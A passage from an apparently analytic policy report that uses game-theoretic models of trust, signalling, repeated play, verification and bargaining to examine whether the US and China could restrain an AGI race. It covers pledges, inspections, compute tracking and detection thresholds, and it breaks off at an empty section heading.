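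Fear encourages restraint only if both states have it and each knows that the other does. An untrustworthy rival always races and a trustworthy one may, so a state can't be more confident that its rival will hold back than that its rival is trustworthy. Suppose Washington and Beijing are each 50 percent sure that the other is trustworthy, with c = 6 for Washington and c = 4 for Beijing. Washington's trust is above its threshold of 40 percent, but Beijing's is below its threshold of 60 percent, so Beijing races. If Washington works this out, it races too. Evidence of danger is therefore most useful when it is common knowledge.

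In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) starts from dangers she thinks both governments fear, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves or build their own successors. She proposes that they agree on early warning signs, including rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs showed that safeguards could not keep up with the approaching danger, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Negotiating the list of signs might also show each side what the other fears. But a government can dislike the idea of catastrophe and still want to win more than it fears losing control.

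Kydd's account of the Cold War suggests that mistrust is not always a mistake. He argues that the United States was mainly seeking security and had good reason to distrust a potentially expansionist Soviet Union. In his model, rational states can spiral into hostility even when both prefer to cooperate, but a spiral is much more likely to involve at least one state that does not.

### What makes a gesture convincing

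A gesture of goodwill gives a rival evidence of trustworthiness only if it requires a sacrifice that a trustworthy state would accept and an untrustworthy one would not. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

Suppose Beijing knows that Washington is trustworthy, but Washington doubts Beijing and is racing. If Beijing makes a gesture that convinces Washington, Washington will restrain itself. A trustworthy Beijing, with c = 4, would then move from mutual racing to mutual restraint and gain 4. An untrustworthy Beijing, with c = 1, would move from mutual racing to racing alone and gain 2.4. The gesture is therefore convincing if it costs more than 2.4 and less than 4. If it costs less, both types will make it, and if it costs more, neither will.

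Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that such a middle range often exists in practice. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes this objection, which its supporters call the "Goldilocks problem", and Kydd's reply. In Kydd's model, the states play twice, and the first round can be for lower stakes. A state that is exploited in the first round then loses less, and one that cooperates shows something about its type before the more important round.

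The table applies his model to the common numbers, with c = 4 for a trustworthy state and c = 1 for an untrustworthy one. It gives the first-round stakes, as a percentage of the second-round stakes, at which only trustworthy states cooperate.

| Initial trust on both sides | Lowest stakes that expose an untrustworthy state | Highest stakes a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20% |
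| 20% | 22% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 100% |

If trust is 30 percent and the first round is half as important as the second, a trustworthy state gains 0.6 on average by restraining itself in the first round, while an untrustworthy state that pretended to be trustworthy would lose 0.33. If the first round were only a tenth as important, the untrustworthy state would pretend, because it would give up little for the chance to exploit its rival later. With a single round, both kinds of state would race, because trust is below the required 60 percent. With two rounds, even states that begin with 10 percent trust can reassure each other if the stakes in the first round are small enough.

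Kydd uses the end of the Cold War as an illustration. Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of dramatic and often unilateral steps to withdraw Soviet power from Europe. An expansionist leader would not have taken these steps, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious Western observers that he was not expansionist.

People may be harder to reassure than the model implies. Yoder and Haynes had 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, play the two-round game for money. Cooperation in the second round was most common when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicts. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, 60 to 80 percent of trustworthy pairs still failed to cooperate at those stakes. In *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on the American public, Kim (2022) found that people readily took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep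 hostility but were slower to believe friendlier signals.

### Pauses, open facilities and chips

An announced pause in AI development is weak evidence of good intentions, because an untrustworthy state could announce one and carry on in secret. It might also pause openly if it were well ahead or needed time to fix a faulty model. Wagman believes the AI developers she met were sincerely worried, but thinks it fair to ask whether companies calling for a slowdown are also protecting their competitive interests. A pause would be more convincing if the rival could observe it and use the time to catch up.

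Opening facilities to a rival's experts is a better test of intentions, because a state with a secret project has more to hide than a trustworthy one. But a trustworthy state also has secrets, so it might let foreign experts watch a safety test and still refuse them full access to its data centres.

Relaxing chip export controls helps a rival directly, but the concession might have to be very large. In the RAND model, with A − B = 8, each percentage point of a state's chance of being first is worth 0.08. If the United States had to prove its intentions with chips alone, it would have to give up more than 30 points to pass the 2.4 mark, which would reduce its chance of being first from 50 percent to less than 20 percent if the race began even. Chip sales also earn money, so a state that plans to race might make them anyway. One advantage is that the seller can't easily take the chips back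 if its intentions change.

A series of smaller steps would be easier to accept, but the stakes of each step have to be large enough, compared with what comes later, to separate the two types. Even at 10 percent trust, the first step in the table has to matter about a tenth as much as the race to AGI. If AGI is expected to provide a decisive strategic advantage, a short pause or an ordinary chip sale is probably too small.

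### A pledge about how to use AI

Patell and Guest propose that the United States pledge not to threaten other states' survival, even if it gains a decisive advantage in AI. They call this a strategy of restraint. The pledge concerns how the United States would use AI rather than how fast it develops the technology, but it could still ease the race. If a believable pledge raised the value of coming second (B) from 2 to 5 for a rival with c = 4, g would fall to 1.5 and the rival's trust threshold would fall from 60 to 38 percent.

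Their main aim is to discourage rivals from starting a preventive war, and here Kydd's condition for reassurance can fail. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in such a war, and an aggressive United States would gain 20 by crushing its rivals later. A restrained United States would sacrifice up to 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would sacrifice up to 30. An aggressive country would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so spending money up front, or a fixed sum in later instalments, can't show rivals which type they are facing.

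A penalty that a state suffers only if it breaks its promise works better. If the penalty were above 20, even an aggressive United States would keep its word, and the rival would be safe without knowing whether the United States was aggressive. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. A public pledge puts America's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit. Foreign governments may have no way to punish a state that has already overpowered them.

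Patell and Guest think the United States could begin some fairly modest measures soon. Along with regular diplomacy, it could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes, covert action and secret weapons programmes. None of these would be enough alone, though several together might be. Some could backfire. New rules for AI-designed weapons, for example, might suggest that such weapons were on the way.

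Stronger measures are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. But an aggressive United States might retake the chips by force, and either side might try to deceive the sensors these systems rely on. A deposit that looks huge today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept such limits on its sovereignty, and they are not sure it should.

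They are more optimistic if rivals are uncertain about what will happen. Suppose a rival would lose 10 in a preventive war and 100 if it were crushed, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being crushed is above 10 percent. It sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would use it. The overall chance is 15 percent, so the rival attacks. If the pledge lowers the last figure to 30 percent, the overall chance falls to 7.5 percent and the rival waits, even though it doesn't completely believe the pledge.

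### When intentions change

Even a completely convincing signal shows only what a state's current leaders want. Later leaders may be more aggressive, and the current ones may change once they have overwhelming power. With the same losses of 10 and 100, a rival that expects the United States to gain a decisive advantage should attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of such a change, even if it has no doubt that American leaders mean well today.

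Regular diplomacy can provide new evidence, but it can't show how leaders will behave with power they have never had. Laws that require congressional approval would also bind later presidents, if they obeyed them. Chips held abroad would give any leader more to lose from aggression, whatever their intentions, but this is among the measures Washington is least likely to accept.

If a rival expects to catch up in a few years, a commitment that holds until then could be enough to reassure it. Yoder and Haynes also point to later models in which states can still reassure each other while the balance of power is shifting. These models show that reassurance is possible in principle, but the shift in power from AGI could be larger and faster than any that states have faced.

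An agreement could instead try to prevent the shift. Under a ban like Katzke and Futerman's, states would have to trust each other to keep the ban, but not to use superintelligence well. Wagman thinks an agreement can work without much trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences are serious enough to deter it. Each state could then rely on inspections and penalties instead of guessing what the other's leaders want.

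## Repeated-play models: how the game changes as AGI approaches

Governments choose between restraint and racing repeatedly. Every year they set budgets, approve data centres and revise safety rules, and each can see some of what the other did the year before. A state that would gain from cheating now may therefore hold back if cheating would start a race.

### The threat of future racing

Suppose both states in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 7, 3 and 0, adopt a grim trigger strategy, in which each restrains itself as long as the other does and races forever after any breach. A state that cheats gains 3 in that round (10 instead of 7) and loses 4 in every later round (3 instead of 7). If there is always at least a 43 percent chance of another round, the expected loss outweighs the gain and neither state cheats.

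The threat of punishment fails if both states know which round is the last. Neither can punish a breach in that round, so both race. Because they will race in the last round whatever happens before it, a breach in the second-to-last round also goes unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no known end, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation, a result known as the folk theorem.

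Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI doesn't fit the standard repeated game, because it arrives only once and its arrival ends the game. The second half of their RAND report adds this one-time ending to the repeated game.

### RAND's model over time

In each round, each state either restrains or races. With probability h, AGI arrives, the game ends and both states receive the payoffs of the one-shot model. Otherwise, each state collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI and they play again. (The RAND report uses p for the chance that AGI does not arrive in a round, so h = 1 − p.)

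Suppose each state's interim return is 1 if both restrain, 0.5 if both race, 1.5 if it races alone and 0 if it restrains alone. With g = 2.4 and c = 1, the single-play game and the contest for interim returns are both prisoner's dilemmas.

A state that cheats gains g − c = 1.4 if AGI arrives in the same round. If AGI does not arrive, it gains 0.5 in interim returns, and then both states race until the end. That race costs it c, plus 0.5 in each remaining round without AGI, of which there will be (1 − h)/h on average. Restraint therefore holds if

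h(g − c) + 0.5(1 − h) < (1 − h)(c + 0.5(1 − h)/h).

The left side is the gain from cheating and the right side is the expected punishment.

| Chance of AGI in each round (h) | Gain from cheating | Expected punishment | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59 | 4.95 | Yes |
| 30% | 0.77 | 1.52 | Yes |
| 40% | 0.86 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.75 | No |

Restraint fails once h passes about 45 percent, even though the prize and the danger are the same in every row. Without the threat of punishment, restraint would fail in every row, because a country does better by racing alone both before AGI and when it arrives.

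This result requires that the two states have the same payoffs, see each other's moves after every round, and discount the future only because AGI may end the game. It also requires that racing affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, and that a state that cheats keeps no lead, since the odds return to even once both race. If the cheating state instead kept a 60 percent chance of winning the race that followed, restraint would fail at about 33 percent rather than 45 percent.

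The returns earned before AGI arrives matter even more. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is unlikely in any given round, restraint can last if it earns more per round than mutual racing. Restraint could earn more if hurried products often fail, but Fudenberg and Koh assume that two firms both earn more when they advance together. If mutual racing earned 1.2 per round in the example instead of 0.5, restraint would fail even at h = 10 percent, because a long race would reward defection instead of punishing it.

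### How quickly a rival can respond

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm sees its rival's speed and can respond at once. A shared disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Two firms that start at the threshold can keep pace with it indefinitely if and only if each does at least as well that way as by racing. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because a firm that cheats has no time to profit before its rival responds.

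Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because keeping to the threshold sacrifices less growth. With the profit figures from their examples and a constant disaster rate above the threshold, pacing requires a disaster rate of at least 0.5 if safety advances at half the top speed of development, but only 0.1 if it advances at 90 percent of that speed. Racing also remains an equilibrium until the disaster rate reaches twice the minimum for pacing, so between those two rates the firms face something like a stag hunt.

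A round in the RAND model can represent the time a state needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year. Restraint fails if each round lasts a year, but if each lasts a month, h is only about 6 percent and restraint holds easily, even with interim returns cut to a twelfth. Restraint therefore depends on how close AGI is relative to the time a state needs to notice a breach and respond. Faster detection could save an agreement, although in a RAND model from 2026, verification weakens near AGI.

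A permanent race is also a severe penalty for what might be a false alarm. At h = 10 percent, the states could deter cheating by racing for two rounds and then returning to restraint. At 40 percent they would need four rounds, and above 45 percent no length of punishment would deter cheating.

### An end that both sides can see

The RAND model keeps h fixed, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. In practice, h would probably rise as research accumulates. Suppose h is 10 percent now, but both states know that it will jump to 50 percent in five years and stay there. They will race from then on whatever happened before, so a breach in the year before the jump brings no extra punishment. Both states therefore race in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. Restraint fails today, even though it could have lasted if h had stayed at 10 percent.

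Uncertainty about the date can prevent this. If neither state knows when the jump will come, they can maintain restraint until it does, as long as the chance of a jump before the next round is below about 42 percent. If both governments believed a precise forecast, it might start a race that a vaguer forecast would not.

### Forces in both directions

Approaching AGI could also change the payoffs themselves.

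| Input | Pull toward racing | Pull toward restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Prize (A − B) | Benefits that are closer and more certain are worth more today. | Rivals may copy advances quickly, so coming second costs less. |
| Racer's edge (0.5 − x) | The route to AGI is clearer, so extra effort is more likely to decide the race. | Little time is left for extra speed to build a lead. |
| Perceived catastrophe cost (c) | Successful safety tests make the danger look smaller. | Visible accidents make it look larger. |
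| Time left to punish | Fewer rounds remain before AGI. | Better monitoring lets a rival respond sooner. |

The prize and the racer's edge probably rise on balance, but neither is certain to. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls a hurried developer and reduces its first-mover advantage. A larger prize also doesn't necessarily favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage is as good a reason to cooperate as to race.

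Visible accidents may do the most to strengthen restraint, and the shrinking time left to punish defection may do the most to weaken it. If h, the chance that AGI arrives in the next round, is 50 percent, restraint holds when c is above 1.2. At 90 percent, c must be above 2.2, and if AGI is certain to arrive in the next round, c must exceed g, as in the one-shot game. An accident that raised c from 1 to 1.5 would make restraint hold at 50 percent but not at 90. If an accident raised c to 4, the one-shot game would become a stag hunt, and restraint could hold however close AGI was. But if the prize then doubled, g would rise to 4.8 and the one-shot game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

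*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that accidents short of an existential disaster would not slow a race. Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and gives the whole prize to whoever deploys first. A catastrophe would cost each state 100. Going first beats coming second if the prize is above 20, but deploying yields an expected gain only if the prize is above 120. Between those values, a state deploys at an expected loss because it would lose more by coming second. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 raises the upper threshold to 1,020 but leaves the lower one at 20.

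This calculation assumes that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. It leaves out the possibility that both states wait, and the harm from a catastrophe matters to the decision when that is possible. An accident may not persuade a racing state to stop alone, but it could stabilize a joint halt that would previously have collapsed, provided each state trusted the other to stop.

### How close AGI might be

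Estimates of h vary widely. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the length of the tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while the political scientist Sarah Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years.

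In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050. This forecast uses a demanding definition of AGI and assumes that it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

If a round lasts a year, an even chance of AGI by 2050 means that h is about 3 percent. A government that shared Brundage's forecast would put h above 50 percent. Restraint can fail even if only one government believes in a short timeline. That government has reason to cheat, and if the other realises this, it has reason to race as well.

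### A long approach or a fast one

Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. States can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in private code, data and computing clusters. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI faster would shorten the dangerous period, if governments could track one another's progress through published tests and the scale of computing in use. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

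Brundage sees unrestrained speed as the danger, because competitors cut corners to keep up. In 2025 he noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but outside testers now typically had only days or weeks. Governments would also have little time to adapt. The superpowers took years to develop deterrence and ways of managing crises, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months, which might lead a frightened state to attack first.

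Repeated play gives some support to Kreps. If each round has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent over two rounds and 64 percent over 20. Under a grim trigger, one false alarm ends restraint for good. But states could reduce the risk of a permanent breakdown by using shorter punishments, which work best when AGI is still far away. Speed raises h and leaves less time for any punishment to work.

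Her case for speed also depends heavily on openness, which would reduce uncertainty on a slow path too. She concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. Her nuclear comparison is also weak, because the crises she lists came after the atomic bomb was built and so give little reason to expect that AGI's arrival would end the uncertainty.

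*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that reliable monitoring would calm the early race, since a leader who could see that its rival was far behind could be careful with less risk of being overtaken. Close to AGI, monitoring could instead trigger a rush to deploy, because a laggard who saw that it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system first. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize, so that the laggard has less to fear from coming second.

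## Models with hidden cheating: what verification is worth

In most models of repeated play, each state can see what the other has done. But a state that broke a pact on AI would try to hide the breach, and its rival would have to judge from satellite images, power readings and inspectors' reports. How good that evidence has to be depends on which game the states are playing.

### What a chance of detection is worth

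Let d be the chance that the honest side discovers cheating early enough to join the race on equal terms. A state that cheats in secret then ends up in a mutual race (P) with probability d, and races alone (T) with probability 1 − d. Keeping the pact is better if d is above

(T − R) / (T − P).

In the first RAND model, the minimum d is 1 − c/g. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 2.4 and c = 1, d has to be at least 58 percent, so inspectors could miss two breaches in five and the pact would still hold.

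In the stag hunt with c = 4, a state that trusts its rival doesn't need to be deterred from cheating. Detection still helps, because an honest state that catches a cheat in time gets P rather than S. The trust threshold falls from g/c to (1 − d)g/c, so a 50 percent chance of detection cuts the threshold from 60 percent to 30 percent.

| Chance of timely detection (d) | Trust needed in the prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Trust needed in the stag hunt (c = 4) |
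|---|---|---|
| 0% | No level is enough | 60% |
| 50% | No level is enough | 30% |
| 60% | 96% | 24% |
| 80% | 48% | 12% |
| 90% | 24% | 6% |

Verification deters cheating in the prisoner's dilemma and reassures states in the stag hunt. But once d passes 58 percent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt too, so each state still has to expect the other to comply before it will comply itself.

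All this assumes that the honest side would respond to a breach. In chicken it would not, because giving way is the better reply to a racing rival. The response must also come in time. If a cheat keeps a 60 percent chance of winning after its rival joins the race, the required detection rate in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 58 to 87.5 percent. The required rate also rises with the stakes, reaching 92 percent if coming second is worth −30 instead of 2.

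### Missed violations and false alarms

Evidence of cheating is rarely clear. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI policy, Daley (2026) notes that seismologists in 1963 could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Similarly, a jump in a data centre's power use could mean a secret training run or heavier use of a chatbot. Inspectors who act on weak evidence will catch more cheats but also accuse more honest states.

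The next table compares three standards of evidence, using invented error rates. Any alarm starts a race between the states, so a false alarm lowers each state's payoff by c.

| Standard | Cheating caught in time | False alarms | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Stag hunt (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 30% | Pact holds, worth 5.7 | Needs 9% trust, worth 4.8 |
| Middle | 75% | 10% | Pact holds, worth 5.9 | Needs 17% trust, worth 5.6 |
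| Lenient | 55% | 2% | Pact fails | Needs 28% trust, worth 5.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the middle of the three standards is best because it is the most lenient one that still deters cheating. In the stag hunt, two states with at least 28 percent trust in each other should choose the lenient standard, because a false alarm does more harm there than a missed violation.

If both sides retaliate only after two independent inspections have both raised alarms, false alarms at the middle standard drop from 10 percent to 1 percent. But the chance of catching a cheat also drops, from 75 percent to 56 percent, which is slightly too low to deter cheating in the prisoner's dilemma.

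The two games also differ in how a state should treat an alarm. If a pact works in the prisoner's dilemma, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. The states have to retaliate anyway, because each would benefit from cheating if the other ignored alarms. In the stag hunt, a state can weigh an alarm against how much it already trusted its rival. At the middle standard, a state that was 95 percent sure of its rival's restraint should still be 72 percent sure after an alarm, which is above the 60 percent it needs to keep restraining itself. A state that was 80 percent sure should now be only 35 percent sure, and it would race.

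### Oversight at home

A government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't prove to a rival that those companies are obeying a limit. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, 2026) starts from this problem and adds secrecy to the repeated game. In the model's first stage, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its AI industry beyond what domestic policy requires. In the second, which lasts until AGI arrives, each state chooses in every period whether to comply, race openly or cheat covertly.

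The common numbers, again with c = 1, show why the first stage matters. A state loses by racing openly, because the rival responds and both get 5 instead of 6. It gains by cheating covertly unless d is at least 58 percent, so each state has to make its own industry visible enough to reach that level. The pact is worth 1 to each, so neither will accept oversight that lowers its payoff by more than that. Suppose oversight lowers one state's payoff by 0.4 and that of the other, which has more to hide, by 1.2. The second state refuses the pact, although the joint gain of 2 exceeds the joint loss of 1.6. The first state could solve this by compensating the second for part of its loss. Sytsma and Moon recommend something similar, in the form of technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms, because the state that loses more from transparency determines whether restraint is feasible.

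Doubt can also prevent a pact that would leave both states better off. If oversight lowers each state's payoff by 0.4 and is wasted unless both build it, a state should build only if it is more than 40 percent sure that the other will. Choosing whether to build oversight is then itself a stag hunt. In RAND's model, too, two rivals that would prefer restraint can remain opaque because each doubts that the other will become transparent.

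Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating without inspectors, but deterring cheating aimed at reaching AGI first still requires detection. Both detection and the threat of punishment deter less as AGI seems nearer. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project. If AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving each month, they find the project before AGI arrives about 83 percent of the time. If AGI's monthly chance is 10 percent, that falls to 47 percent. It drops below the required 58 percent once AGI's monthly chance passes about 7 percent.

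At that point, according to Sytsma and Moon, only penalties that take effect after AGI may still deter cheating. A treaty could, for example, deny a cheat its share of the benefits. They advise governments to prepare such penalties early, while the threat of detection can still support them. But a decisive winner could ignore these penalties, just as it could ignore those behind an American pledge of restraint.

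### An agreement with a clock

Time can also run out because computing power keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind it, both of which pause their most advanced work. In this report's notation, the payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. By the rule above, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

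During the pause, both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore moves faster. A follower that started one at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch the halted leader, but one that started after two years would need only 5.7. Inspectors then have less time to find the project, so monitoring has to be more intensive and costs more. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the pact is worth after month 18.9. Halving the price of monitoring extends the pact to month 31.8, while doubling the price rules out a pact from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own work, the pact is worth the cost of monitoring only until month 10.9.

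Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower that keeps pace through its own research, rather than by copying the leader, would catch up in six months, and no pact is possible at the baseline cost. In this model, a close contest makes a truce harder to keep, though it may also make one more sensible, as Lawfare's article argued.

The dates deserve little weight. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and the inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. Yet in one of its simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, and the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first. The mechanism is more useful than the dates. The window shrinks because computing power grows, so a pause that also stopped the installation of new chips would slow or stop the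 shrinking.

### Seeing too much

Inspectors who can find a secret AI project may find other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. A deal can work only if the monitor is likely enough to detect cheating (the transparency requirement) and doesn't learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal (the security requirement).

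If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. When inspections also expose the state's weaknesses, there may be no level of openness that deters cheating without exposing too much. States then have to settle for limits they can check from outside, or go without a deal.

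Suppose inspections teach one state enough to improve its odds in an open race. Under the common payoffs with c = 1, it gains by breaking the pact once those odds pass 62.5 percent. With c = 4, it gains nothing by breaking the pact even if it is certain to win, because its payoff would be 10 − 4 = 6, the same as from mutual restraint. States that fear catastrophe can therefore show each other much more without giving either a reason to break the pact, and they also need less inspection to begin with.

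Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only large warships, which foreign spies could count without inspections. The arms races in the study account for about 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, which suggests that the problem is common, though not that it caused all of that spending.

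The trade-off is worst for technologies that are easy to hide, resemble civilian goods or share buildings with other secrets. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe, whose *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how civilian uses of a technology affect arms control. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI falls between the two. A big cluster of chips is easy to recognise, but it may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces.

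### What inspectors could check now

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count, because few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML supplies all the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that states could track new chips from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if tracking failed.

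Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the facilities for only 15 percent. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably do better. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run will need fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become unworkable before any other part of enforcement. They consider only technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept inspectors with physical access to every chip.

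Inside a data centre that inspectors know about, the task is to check what the chips are doing without learning the owner's secrets. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a way to do this:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each computation, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
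2. The owner later submits the real data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. The string proves that the owner has not altered them.
3. A program there, which both sides have reviewed, checks the data against the treaty and reports only the result.

Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce such strings. New devices on the data centre's network could also do it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy these devices after as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and difficulty of installing them at scale remain unknown. Redesigned chips would take several years to become a meaningful share of the total. Overall, Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules for data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They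 expect limits on AI weapons to stay hard to verify even then.

Newer engineering work is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one such device, which would tap all traffic entering and leaving a cluster. The paper does not cover clusters that a state has not declared.

Research is harder to monitor than computing, because a better algorithm can exist in a few people's heads and a few files. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some for exposing covert projects and others for monitoring organisations that states have declared as high-risk. It ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits. Daley points out that an agreement that limits only training runs would also miss capabilities that developers add by letting a finished model compute for longer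 when it answers.

These findings suggest that d would be high for a giant training run in a known data centre and low for a small hidden cluster running efficient new algorithms, but they aren't enough to estimate d.

### The sceptics' case

Daley worries that better instruments for verification could make agreement harder, whereas David Sacks might have meant that the instruments are too weak when he said of China that "we can't verify". A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see. The inspectors' reports are then less certain, so opponents of the treaty at home can demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive inspections. AI improves both monitoring and spying, since the analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also work out a laboratory's schedule from innocuous data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had made the same point about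 small satellites and AI in general, arguing that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier.

Daley adds that no instrument can determine how much doubt a government should accept. In the 1963 talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, and neither number came from the science. Such disputes are hard to settle because the detection rate people require depends on the value they give d. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a negotiator who thinks coming second is tolerable can accept 58 percent detection, while a critic who thinks it would be ruinous can insist on 92 percent, even if they agree about everything the inspectors can do.

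Supporters of verification, such as Wagman, reply that it doesn't have to be perfect, and the condition on d supports this. The trade-off with secrecy can also change. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. If so, the tools would ease Coe and Vaynman's security requirement but leave the transparency requirement in place. Daley agrees with this aim and proposes joint tests of what each tool detects and leaks, but regards the claim that it can be achieved against a hostile state's intelligence services as conjecture. Nobody has yet tried such a system on a pact between rivals, so the sceptics' doubts about leaks are reasonable, but their argument is weaker when they treat any possible evasion as fatal.

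Time may be a more serious constraint than technology. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification measures. Scientists spent two decades designing the monitoring system for the later nuclear test ban. If rules for data centres need five years of serious effort and AGI arrives in four, inspectors will be ready too late. Even if AGI takes six years, they will start work just as detection is becoming less of a deterrent.

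## Bargaining models and the contest over rules, forums and shares

States must agree on a limit before inspectors can enforce it. Some political scientists think reaching agreement is harder than enforcing it, because every side would usually prefer any of several arrangements to no agreement, but each wants a different one.

Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that states dealing with radio, satellites and telephones mostly disagreed about where to settle on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no state can do better unless another does worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the problem is to reach the frontier. Krasner thought that power resolved the states' disagreements and that better information and monitoring could not.

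Krasner's cases varied with how much the states disagreed and how unequal they were. Radio frequencies, which Stein also discussed, caused little conflict until new technologies gave some states new interests and more power. Bargaining strength then decided how frequencies were allocated. In broadcasting and in satellite observation of other countries, states disputed the basic principles and some were much stronger than others. No regime formed, and Krasner wrote that the stronger states had "simply done what they pleased".

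Krasner's argument adds to the theory of enforcement without replacing it. Keohane (2010) points out in *Stephen Krasner* that Krasner admitted the two were logically consistent. In *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light*, Farrell (2024) recalls a similar argument by the political scientist Jack Knight, who used coordination games to show that power shapes social rules more than most economists think.

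### Two pacts that both beat no pact

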